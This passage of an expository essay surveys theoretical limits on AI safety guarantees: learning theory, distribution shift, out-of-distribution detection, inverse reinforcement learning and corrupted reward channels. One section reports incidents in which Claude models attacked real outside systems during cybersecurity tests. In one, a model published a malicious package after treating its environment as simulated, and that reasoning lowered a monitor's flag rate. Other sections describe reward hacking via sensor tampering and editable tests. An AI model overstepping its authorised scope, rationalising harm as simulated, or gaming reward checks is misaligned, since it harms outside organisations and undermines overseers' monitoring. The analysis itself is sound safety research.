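In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a method for predicting the next bit of any sequence of zeros and ones. It considers every program that could be producing the sequence and gives each L-bit program the weight 2⁻ᴸ. It then discards programs that contradict the data and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. Suppose the sequence comes from a process, possibly random, that a K-bit program can describe. Then the squared errors in the predicted probabilities, summed over the infinite future, have an expected total of at most K ln 2 / 2. For a process with a 1,000-bit description, this bound is about 347.

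The bound holds because the true process is one of the candidates and has a weight of at least 2⁻ᴷ. The method therefore assigns the data at least 2⁻ᴷ times their true probability, which limits its total expected logarithmic loss to K ln 2. At each step, the squared error is at most half the expected logarithmic loss.

The argument is simpler when the process isn't random. Each time the method gives the true next bit a probability of ½ or less, the surviving programs lose at least half their total weight. That weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2⁻ᴷ, so the method makes at most K wrong predictions.

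No computer can run this method. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that every learning machine misses some regularity. Suppose a program could make predictions with Solomonoff's guarantee. A slightly longer program could run it and always output the opposite of what it predicts. The first program would then be wrong about every output of the second, even though the guarantee allows only a limited number of errors.

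K also depends on the programming language. Switching languages adds at most the length of a translator to K. That length is the same for every sequence, but a translator of a million bits could raise the bound by about 347,000. Choosing the language therefore amounts to choosing an inductive bias.

Belot also compares how many sequences a method can and cannot learn. A method learns a sequence if all its predictions are correct from some point on. Its own predictions then determine the rest of the sequence, so each sequence it learns is fixed by a finite beginning. There are only countably many finite beginnings (a numbered list could include them all), so every method succeeds on countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. Reversing all of a method's predictions produces what Belot calls an "evil twin", which succeeds only on sequences where the original fails.

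A weaker standard allows infinitely many errors, provided their share of all predictions falls to zero. A prediction method then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but these are still negligible in a topological sense. If two players take turns extending a sequence by as many bits as they like, the player who wants the method to fail can always win by adding enough wrongly predicted bits on each turn to bring the share of errors back up to a half.

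These comparisons range over all conceivable sequences, most of which no program could produce. The computable sequences are countable, so an uncomputable method can learn all of them, as Solomonoff's does. No computable method can learn them all, because for each one there is another computable method that learns everything it learns and more. Real AI systems must be computable, so a criterion that required them to learn every computable sequence would be impossible to meet.

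### Producing valid output without identifying the rule

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) shows how much easier the problem becomes when a system can choose what text to produce instead of having to predict whatever comes next. In the paper's model, a language is any infinite set of strings, such as all the sentences that a grammar allows. The algorithm has a list of candidate languages L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. An adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and shows its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each example, the algorithm outputs a string it has not yet seen, and it never finds out whether that string is in K. Even so, a single algorithm produces only strings in K after some finite step, for any countable list, any K on it and any order of examples.

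Generating from the first language that fits the examples can fail when the languages are nested. Let L₁ be the multiples of 2, L₂ the multiples of 4, L₃ the multiples of 8 and so on, and let K be the multiples of 8. Every multiple of 8 is also a multiple of 2, so this strategy never moves past L₁ and may keep producing invalid numbers such as 2 and 10.

At step t, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method uses only the first t languages. A language is critical if it fits the examples and is contained in every earlier language that fits them. The method generates from the last critical language. Suppose the adversary shows 64, 32, 96 and 160.

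- At step 1, the method considers only L₁ and outputs the smallest unseen member, 2, which is invalid.
- At step 2, it moves to L₂ and outputs 4, also invalid.
- At step 3, it reaches L₃ and outputs 8, which is valid.
- At step 4, it moves on to the multiples of 16 and outputs 16. This language is too small, but all its members are multiples of 8, so the output is valid.

From step 3 onwards, the method never again picks a language that is too large.

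The general proof works because only finitely many languages come before K on the list. If one of them lacks some string of K, it drops out when the adversary shows that string. Once all such languages have dropped out, K lies inside every earlier language that remains, so K is critical. Any critical language further down the list must lie inside K, so generating from it is safe.

The method works even when no learner can identify K. A learner could identify K in the nested example by always guessing the smallest language that fits, but this fails for some other lists. Consider a list that contains "all integers" and, for every s, "all integers from −s upwards". The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upwards", then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards", and so on. If at some stage the learner never makes the expected guess,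 the adversary keeps counting upwards and the learner stays wrong. Otherwise the adversary eventually shows every integer, and the learner guesses wrongly infinitely often. Generating a valid number is still easy, because any integer larger than those shown so far will do.

The guarantee does not require variety. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) point out in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that an algorithm may meet the definition while never producing some of the valid strings. That may be acceptable for safety, since harmless responses remain harmless even when their range is narrow. The guarantee also depends on the list being countable. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) describe an uncountable collection for which an adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a valid string. This matters less for rules that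 people could write down, because there are only countably many finite texts.

### Adding a language to avoid

In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, the only bad outputs are invalid ones. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a harmful language H, which may overlap with the target language K. The adversary picks K and H from two lists and shows strings from both, labelled by the language they come from. A string in both languages may first appear as an example of K and only later as an example of H. The algorithm must eventually output only unseen strings from K∖H, the set of strings in K but not in H. If K∖H is finite or empty, the algorithm must eventually output only ⊥, which signals that no safe output exists.

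The paper argues that this task is at least as hard as identifying a language. Suppose a safe generator exists and someone uses it to identify an unknown language K. They collect the languages that fit the examples so far and compare them in pairs, running the generator with one language as the target and the other as the harmful one. An output of ⊥ indicates that the target lies inside the harmful language. They use these results to sort the languages so that each comes before any larger one that contains it, and guess the first. Languages that lack part of K drop out as examples accumulate, which should leave K at the front. Since identification is impossible for some lists of languages, safe generation would be impossible too.

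This proof has a gap when the lists are infinite. It assumes that at some point all the languages that lack part of K have dropped out, but there may be infinitely many of them. For example, if K is "all integers" in the list of integer languages above, the adversary can show 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on. At every step, some language of the form "from −s upwards" still fits the examples, and it comes first in the sorted list because it is smaller than K. The guess is then wrong for ever, even if the generator makes every comparison correctly. Such flaws are not unusual in this young field. In *GenLimitLib*, Li and Zhang (2026) translated results from 30 papers on the subject into computer-checkable form and recorded 14 claims as inconsistent or contradicted as stated.

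Anastasopoulos and colleagues also give a direct argument that safe generation is still impossible in general. In a simplified version, K is always the set of positive integers. H is either all positive integers or, for some n, the even numbers together with every number from 1 to n. The adversary starts as if n were 1, so every odd number above 1 looks safe. If the algorithm never outputs one of those numbers, it fails, because they really are safe. Once it does, the adversary raises n by one and continues. If this goes on for ever, every positive integer is harmful, and the algorithm fails because it kept producing numbers when it should have settled on ⊥.

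An algorithm that always outputs ⊥ never does harm in this game, so the theorem rules out only algorithms that are both safe and useful. The paper also claims impossibility for a relaxed version, in which any output is acceptable when no safe one exists. The direct argument does not cover that version, so the claim is left unproved.

Some restrictions make safe generation possible. One is that K∖H is infinite for every pair of candidates. The algorithm can then combine a small candidate for K with a large candidate for H, which can simply be the first language that fits the harmful examples. In the nested example, this strategy got stuck on a language that was too large, but here an overly large language only makes the algorithm treat too many strings as harmful, and infinitely many safe ones remain. Safe generation is also possible when K and H share only finitely many strings. All the shared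 strings eventually appear among the examples, and after that every unseen string in K is safe. The paper adds a case in which the algorithm can identify both languages and query whether one lies inside the other.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that an overly generous definition of harm can make the problem intractable, but that it is achievable under narrow definitions. This is encouraging for many individual tasks, but to apply one criterion to all tasks, we would need a reason to expect that every task leaves enough safe options.

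### Mistakes before the guarantee takes effect

Li and Zhang distinguish three meanings of "eventually" by what the deadline may depend on. In generation in the limit, it may depend on both the target language and the order of the examples. In non-uniform generation, it may depend on the target but not the order, and in uniform generation it depends on neither.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every finite list of languages has a uniform deadline, but it may be very late. Suppose two languages share exactly n strings and the adversary shows all of them. The algorithm must now output a string that belongs to at most one of the languages, and the adversary can make the other one the target, so n examples are not enough. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Language Generation in the Limit*, show how large n can be. For two context-free languages, whose grammars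 can describe nested structures such as matched brackets, no program can always calculate a sufficient number of examples from the grammars. For regular languages, which machines with a finite number of internal states can recognise, a formula exists, but it gives a bound of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ examples for just three languages over a two-letter alphabet, each recognised by a ten-state machine. They also construct families of languages which show that this kind of growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

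Feedback can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, study simpler machines that never return to a state after leaving it. For three languages of the same size as before, their bound is 2²⁸, or about 268 million examples. If the algorithm can make one query about whether a particular string is valid, and the answer is truthful, the bound falls to about 524,000. With two queries, it falls to 1,024.

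Even with a late deadline, an algorithm can make few mistakes. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) gives an algorithm that makes at most log₂ N mistakes on a list of N languages. Every language starts with weight 1, and the algorithm always outputs the unseen string for which the languages containing it have the greatest total weight. After each new example, it removes the languages that don't contain the example and doubles the weight of those that contain the example but not its last output. The total weight never increases, because the languages containing the output had at least as much total weight as those containing the example. The target's weight doubles with each mistake and can't exceed N, so the algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes on a list of a million languages.

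For an infinite list, a version of this algorithm makes at most about 3 log₂ i mistakes when the target is the i-th language, or about 60 for the millionth language. Making so few mistakes can take more time. For some lists, any algorithm that stays close to the best known deadlines must make a number of mistakes proportional to i.

No such bound covers all targets on an infinite list at once. In *No-Regret Language Generation*, Li, Raman and Tewari (2026) consider every language that contains all but finitely many strings. There are countably many of these languages, so generation in the limit is possible. But for any algorithm's first thousand outputs, one of these languages excludes them all, and if it is the target, all thousand are mistakes. With the algorithm of Kleinberg and colleagues, a target that causes a thousand mistakes must be beyond position 10¹⁰⁰ on the list. The order of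 the list therefore determines which targets can be learned with few mistakes, just as the choice of programming language does for Solomonoff's method.

If an early mistake could do irreversible damage, even a bound of one mistake is too weak. Provided that K is on its list, an algorithm can avoid mistakes altogether by producing only strings that belong to every listed language that fits the examples, and otherwise producing nothing. In the nested example, it could output 128 as soon as it had seen 64. On a finite list, it can always produce a string once the uniform deadline has passed. On the list of languages with finite exceptions, however, every unseen string is missing from some language that fits the examples, so this algorithm would never produce anything, and any algorithm that did would risk a mistake.

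## When conditions change between training and use

The guarantees so far assume that a system meets the same distribution of situations in use as in training or testing. This assumption often fails, for example when a warehouse robot moves to a new building or a hospital buys a different scanner. Researchers call such a change distribution shift. A safety criterion for every task has to hold under distribution shift, because people can't sample the conditions of tasks they haven't thought of yet.

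Suppose a robot has an error probability of 0.001 in the warehouse where it was trained, and all its errors occur when someone approaches on a wet floor. In a second warehouse where the floor is always wet, it may be wrong every time someone approaches. For any rule that makes errors, some distribution contains only the situations in which it errs, so its error probability there is 1. Even a rule that makes no errors in training can fail elsewhere, because the training distribution may give zero probability to situations that are common in use. A small ε in training therefore puts no limit on the error under another distribution without an assumption about how the two distributions are related.

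### A bound with three terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a widely used bound for sorting situations into two classes. They call the training conditions the source and the conditions of use the target. If a rule h has error probability ε_S(h) in the source and ε_T(h) in the target, then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + λ.

Here λ (lambda) is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the hypothesis class achieves, and h* is the rule that achieves it. D measures how much the source and target inputs differ. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs.

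The derivation has three steps.

- In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree.
- The two rules disagree at most D more often in the target than in the source.
- In the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens with probability at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Adding these up gives ε_S(h) + D + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the last two terms are λ.

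For example, suppose the robot errs 1% of the time in the first warehouse, D is 3%, and the best shared rule errs 1% of the time in each building, so λ is 2%. The robot's error in the second warehouse is then at most 6%, a bound too weak for a developer who needs an error below 0.1%. Now suppose the floor is wet in 2% of situations in the first warehouse and 60% in the second, and two rules in the class disagree exactly when the floor is wet. D is then at least 58%, which raises the bound to at least 61%, higher than the 50% error of a coin toss. The robot may still work well in the second warehouse, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

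λ can also make the bound empty. If red labels mark 30% of the crates in both warehouses, but mean "safe to stack" in one and "fragile" in the other, no rule that sees only the labels can be right in both places, and λ is at least 30%.

A developer can estimate D without knowing any correct answers in the target, by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more errors the best such classifier makes, the smaller D is. The estimate needs a lot of data, though. For a class with VC dimension 10 and 100,000 inputs each from the source and the target, the theorem adds about 20 percentage points to the bound for sampling error. A developer cannot estimate λ from unlabelled inputs, because it depends on the correct answers in the target.

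### Similar inputs or a shared rule alone

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that no learner can in general succeed with only a small D or only a small λ. Their learner receives labelled examples from the source and unlabelled ones from the target. The result holds even under the common covariate shift assumption, which says that the correct label for a given situation is the same in both places and only the frequencies of situations change. Whether only D or only λ is small, for any learner and any number of examples, there is a task on which the learner's error is at least one half with probability at least one half.

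A hypothetical machine with 2,000 speed settings shows why similar inputs are not enough. The training data cover the odd-numbered settings, which are all safe, but in use the machine runs only at even-numbered ones. The class consists of rules of the form "safe below setting t". Two such rules disagree on a block of consecutive settings. The numbers of odd and even settings in any block differ by at most one, so D is only 0.001.

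The even settings might all be safe or all be unsafe. Covariate shift holds in both cases, since no setting occurs in both training and use. The learner also receives the same data in both cases, so by the pairing argument from the no-free-lunch proof, its error is at least a half in one of them.

A simplified version of the other construction shows why a good shared rule is not enough. Suppose the training data cover speeds from 0 to 99 evenly, and the machine is safe below 97 but shakes dangerously from 97 to 99. In use, it runs only between 99 and 100. If speeds from 99 to 100 are safe, the rule "always safe" is wrong on about 2% of the training data and never wrong in use. If they are unsafe, the rule "safe only below 97" is never wrong in training or in use. A good shared rule exists in both cases, but the training data do not show which rule it is.

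A common remedy gives more weight to the training examples that most resemble the situations in use. Suppose the training data extend to 100 and the speeds above 99 are safe. An ordinary learner picks "safe below 97" over "always safe" because it is wrong on 1% of the training data rather than 2%. A learner that puts most weight on speeds above 99 picks "always safe". If the machine has not changed, the remedy replaces a rule that is always wrong in use with one that is always right. If a worn part has made those speeds dangerous, it does the reverse. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give a similar pair of examples, and a learner cannot tell from the unlabelled data which one it faces.

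The theorems apply only to learners that have no labelled examples from the target. In both constructions, a single labelled test at a speed used in practice would settle the matter. The theorems therefore strongly support testing systems in the conditions where people will use them, but they give little reason to avoid ever moving a system to new conditions.

Unlabelled examples from the target can still help under stronger assumptions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner describe settings where most of the data can be unlabelled, although the total amount needed grows without limit as the number of possible situations grows.

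### Noticing that an input is unfamiliar

In the second construction, a learner that refused to run at unfamiliar speeds would avoid the dangerous mistake, provided stopping is harmless. It would have to recognise unfamiliar inputs, a problem known as out-of-distribution detection. The detector is trained only on familiar inputs but must then handle any others that occur.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024, extending their 2022 conference paper) proves that no detector works for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. One obstacle is that the two distributions can overlap. Suppose identical blurred images make up a tenth of both the familiar and the unfamiliar inputs. The detector should accept these images if unfamiliar inputs are rare and reject them if unfamiliar inputs are common. The training data do not show how common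 unfamiliar inputs will be, so no detector can come close to the best result in both cases.

A second theorem covers cases where in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs never overlap. Even with finite VC dimension, which makes ordinary two-way classification learnable, detection is impossible in general if the rules can accept unlimited numbers of inputs and every input is rejected by at least one rule. For detectors built from standard fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues show that success in all such cases is possible only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images form a finite set, but it is too large for this result to offer much practical reassurance. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

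Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen this result. They place no restriction on the rules and let the number of examples depend on the task, as in the guarantees without a deadline in the previous section. If a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no detector has an expected error below α(1 − α) for every non-overlapping pair. When α is 10%, this bound is 9%, while accepting every input gives an error of 10%. A guarantee covering every pair can therefore improve on having no detector by at most one percentage point.

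The same paper shows that detection becomes possible if there is a known gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ (tau) from every familiar one, a detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example will never accept an unfamiliar input. It will also reject fewer familiar inputs as the number of examples grows. If the familiar inputs also lie in a region of known size, some fixed number of examples is enough for every such task.

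That number may be enormous. If each input consists of 20 measurements and familiar inputs fill a cube ten times as wide as the gap, covering the cube takes more than 10²¹ examples. Real data usually have more structure, which reduces the number.

Other assumptions can replace the gap. The cautious temperature learner in the previous section works because the safe temperatures form an unbroken range. The natural extension to two measurements accepts everything inside the smallest polygon that contains the examples. This fails if nearly all familiar inputs lie on the rim of a disc, because the polygon touches the rim only at the examples, so the detector rejects almost every new familiar input. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no other detector solves the problem in general. The problem becomes solvable if the familiar inputs are spread out with a density, which prevents them from concentrating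 on the rim, but there is still no uniform deadline.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors succeed because real data have favourable properties. That is plausible, and it makes detection a reasonable safeguard for many individual tasks. But a universal criterion would need these properties to hold for every task, including those where a new and dangerous situation looks just like an old one.

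### Training for a chosen amount of change

Developers can prepare for a shift instead of trying to detect it. In distributionally robust training, they choose a distance measure and a radius ρ (rho), then train a rule to minimise its largest error across all distributions within ρ of the training distribution.

Suppose 95% of a driving system's training data come from daytime and 5% from night. Rule A errs 1% of the time by day and 21% at night, for an average of 2%. Rule B errs 3% of the time by day and 5% at night, for an average of 3.1%. Ordinary training selects A because its average error is lower. Robust training can instead minimise the worst error over all mixtures with up to 50% night driving. A's error can then reach 11% and B's only 4%, so robust training selects B.

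The 4% guarantee covers changes in the mixture up to the chosen limit, but not fog, which occurs in neither part of the data. A related guarantee applies when no situation becomes more than k times as common as in training. An error of ε can then grow to at most kε, or 2% for ε = 0.001 and k = 20. No finite k covers a situation that never occurred in training. The developer could extend the guarantee to every possible distribution, but then any rule that errs anywhere has a worst-case error of 1.

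In 2022, Langosco and colleagues gave a well-known example of a change that training had not covered. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This kind of failure, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal, is known as goal misgeneralisation. In the bound, λ was zero because "get the coin" was a perfect rule both in training and afterwards. D was large because "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour in training but often to different behaviour afterwards. Robust training would have helped only if its set of distributions included levels with the coin somewhere else.

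### Claude models that treated real systems as part of an exercise

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) analyses a more serious case, four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models.

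Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first three incidents largely as operational failures, in which Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. The September assessment withdrew that explanation as too simple. It found that Claude's reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, and that the models were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

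In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. To test whether the evidence supported this, researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but during the run the model had clearly judged only 1% that way. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but mostly did not do so during the task.

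The researchers also replayed parts of the run with changes. When they gave the model stronger evidence that the system was real, just before it committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the system was or might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative instead. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model immediately in 90% of replays when it was the latest message, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

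In another incident, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It later recognised a real company's name and stopped, but in replays from that point it stopped only 5.5% of the time. When researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, it always stopped. In replays from the point where its original target had disappeared, it always abandoned the task when given an explicit way to do so without penalty.

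Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. More evidence that the target was real barely changed its behaviour. It engaged with the target system in about 69% of replays, compared with 23% when a notice on the system said that access was not permitted and none when its instructions explicitly prohibited it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon a task that had become impossible, then also treated outside systems as part of its exercise.

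Anthropic did not find a single root cause. It notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so the models may lean towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its surroundings were simulated, which was true. This is a version of the red-label problem, because a website that is a harmless prop can look the same as one that belongs to somebody. Anthropic also thinks it was a mistake to train Mythos 5 without some environments that rewarded the model for accepting that a task could not be done.

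In a simulated reconstruction, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models had lower but still concerning rates of 31% (Claude Opus 5) and 33% (Claude Mythos 5.1). The newer models took these actions only after their output had described the environment as simulated, which it was. The result therefore doesn't show how they would act on a real system that they misclassified as a simulation.

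These findings come from only a handful of incidents. Other language models graded many of the responses, and the wording of a question could change a model's answer. Tools for reading the models' internal states gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express. The comparisons between altered and unaltered replays are stronger evidence because they depend less on trusting the model's account of itself.

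### Criteria that depend on what the system believes

A developer may want an AI to follow the rule "never attack a real outsider's system". The AI can apply only a version that refers to its own beliefs, meaning whatever it treats as true when it chooses an action. An example is "never attack a system that you take to be a real outsider's". The two rules permit the same actions as long as the AI's beliefs are accurate, but if they are wrong, it can follow the second rule while breaking the first.

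Putting a probability in the criterion helps only partly. During one replay, researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real. It answered 5%, and when they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. A rule that handed the decision to a person whenever the estimated chance of harm exceeded one in a thousand would probably have stopped it at either figure. But such a rule relies on the system's own estimate, and pressure to finish the task can distort that estimate along with the rest of the system's reasoning. When researchers asked similar questions at later points in the run, the model acknowledged possible real-world effects less and less often, and almost never by the time it published the package.

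The same belief can mislead a separate monitor. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

A criterion can avoid this weakness by relying on something outside the system's reasoning. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Such isolation works like the railway relay, but somebody still has to check that the connection is closed. In these tests, the people who wrote "no internet access" in the instructions were mistaken first, and then the models were too.

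## Inferring the criterion from human behaviour and reward signals

The learning guarantees so far mostly rely on somebody correctly labelling situations as safe or unsafe. For many tasks nobody can write down the criterion behind such labels, so developers try to infer it from what people do or from the scores they give. The usual framework is reinforcement learning, in which a system takes actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. A policy is a rule that fixes the action in each situation, and its value is the expected total reward from following it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's policy and infers the reward that the person seems to be pursuing. A system can then pursue the same reward, perhaps by better means.

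### One cup of tea, three explanations

Suppose a household robot has watched Ann choose tea over coffee every morning and now has to pick a drink for her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a pair. The reward records what she wants, and the planner turns the reward into behaviour, including all her mistakes. At least three pairs fit Ann's mornings:

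- She likes tea and picks what she likes.
- She dislikes tea and always picks what she likes least.
- She has no preference, and her planner picks tea whatever the reward.

The robot should serve tea in the first case and coffee in the second, and in the third it doesn't matter. Watching Ann for longer won't help, because all three pairs predict tea every morning. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy. So even a robot that knew what Ann would do in every possible situation could not rule out any reward from that knowledge alone.

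A bias towards simplicity helped with the no-free-lunch theorems, but preferring the simplest planner-reward pair does little to rule out useless ones. We again measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the person's whole policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Some useless pairs come close to this minimum. One has a reward of zero for everything and a planner that contains the policy. Another has a reward of 1 for whatever the person would do anyway and a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. Both need only the program for the policy and a few extra lines.

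A realistic pair also has to record where the person goes wrong, for example that Ann smokes but wants to stop. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a lot of extra information, because judgements about what is irrational vary between cultures and even within one person. They offer this only as a conjecture, and part of their argument depends on it. Solomonoff's weighting gives a pair that is 20 bits shorter about a million times as much weight. If the realistic pair were the shortest by even that small margin, the weighting would favour it over the useless ones.

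The result about opposite preferences is firmer. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the realistic pair, and the planner reverses it again before using it, the behaviour stays the same and the program's length changes by little more than two minus signs. Which version is shorter depends on the programming language, so simplicity gives no good reason to favour Ann's actual preferences over their exact opposite.

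The same argument could be made about physics, where a theorist could move information between the laws and the initial conditions without changing any prediction. That does little harm to someone who only wants predictions, but the robot needs to know the reward separately because it will pursue that reward with a different planner.

### What breaks the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann's answer is to add a normative assumption, a belief about reasonable preferences or mistakes that observation alone cannot supply. For example, assuming that people usually pick what they like when the choice is simple would rule out the second explanation of Ann's tea.

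The most common such assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which a person chooses each option with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If Ann had tea on 73% of mornings and coffee on the rest, we would infer that tea is worth about one unit more to her, since ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. How often she chooses coffee therefore indicates how strongly she prefers tea. But systematic mistakes would also be interpreted as preferences, so Ann's smoking would count as evidence that she wants to smoke. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much ambiguity remains under each of the common behavioural models, and how far real behaviour can depart from a model before the inference fails.

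We can infer less about a person's preferences when we assume less about how she chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning what to do. If we assume only that her average regret eventually vanishes, we can infer from her behaviour which action she prefers in each state, but nothing general about how she ranks the others. A robot would need that ranking whenever her first choice was unavailable.

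We also don't know what the person believes. In a poker hand that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, Alice has strong cards, Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. She is rational in both cases, though her goals are exact opposites. Watching her play when she knew Bob's cards would help us tell which goal she has, and so would reading her decision algorithm, if we knew what its internal variables meant.

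Economists have the same difficulty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats behaviour as the result of a reward, beliefs about what will happen, and a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. Without further restrictions, behaviour does not determine all three. Fixing one makes the others easier to infer. For a player serving in a match, for instance, it is reasonable to set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing, which helps in inferring the player's beliefs.

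Some ambiguity remains even if the person is perfectly rational and has accurate beliefs. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that an expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential", an arbitrary number Φ(s) attached to each state s. With discount factor β, the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s fits the behaviour exactly as well as

r(s, a) + β E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

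where s′ is the next state and E is the expected value. In effect, the extra terms move reward from a state to the action that leads there. If a visitor always presses the top button in a lift and goes upstairs, the reward might be for being upstairs or for pressing the top button. A robot can safely use either until an electrician swaps the wires. Watching the visitor in the rewired lift would then show which reward was right. Observing rational people in enough different environments removes this kind of ambiguity, but the perfectly irrational Ann fits the data in every environment.

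### Rewards from an unreliable channel

Developers can also send the system a reward directly. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study what happens when that reward is wrong. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the system observes. Regret is how much less true reward the system gets than it would with the best policy for the actual environment.

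If every true reward and every corruption is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst policy's. Suppose a robot has 100 minutes to divide between the shower and the kitchen, and observes a reward of 1 per minute in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Either both observations are right or the true rewards are swapped. If the robot spends x minutes in the shower, its regret is 100 − x in the first case and x in the second. The larger of these is at least 50, which is half the worst policy's regret of 100.

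The general proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the observations stay the same. The robot therefore behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two sum to a constant. Armstrong and Mindermann use the same theorem to show that a robot serving Ann cannot rule out a regret of half the maximum.

Limiting the number of corrupt states does not always help. Everitt and colleagues construct a set of environments in which most states have a fairly high reward, the system can reach any state and stay there, and at most two states are corrupt. Even a system that tries to maximise true reward, using the observed reward only as evidence, can have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, that is 99% of the maximum. This happens because the system settles on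 the state that looks best, which may be corrupt. A "quantiliser" reduces this risk by picking at random among the states that look good.

The problem arises because the robot learns about the shower only while standing in it, where its sensor doesn't work. Everitt and colleagues solve this with decoupled feedback, which lets the system also learn about a state while in other states. Suppose the robot is told in both rooms that the shower is worth 0 and the kitchen 1, and it knows that at most one room distorts reports. At least one report must then be accurate, and since the two agree, the robot knows both true rewards. If each room reported only on itself, the robot could rule out only one of the four possible combinations of rewards.

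If at most q states distort reports, the system can learn a state's true reward from a report by a state known to be reliable, or from the reports of more than 2q states, because most of those must be correct. If every state meets one of these conditions, the system learns all the true rewards in a finite expected time, and its average regret falls to zero. The theorem also requires that the system can get from any state to any other, so no mistake it makes while exploring can be permanent. That is a strong assumption for a fail-safe system. The proof's upper bound on the expected learning time is also very large, about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps for 100 states, four actions and an expected ten steps between any two states, although the proof has the system explore at random and a better search would be faster.

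Real training partly meets these conditions. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers build rewards from human annotations, AI labels and programs that check the output. An annotator who reads a transcript in an office judges the system's actions from elsewhere. A test program that the system can edit is more like the shower sensor, and moving the program to a separate machine would decouple it. But a majority vote corrects only errors that depend on where the judgement takes place. If all annotators overrate confident answers, hiring more of them adds votes for the same mistake. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that human misjudgements probably need different assumptions.

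### When a proxy is safe to improve

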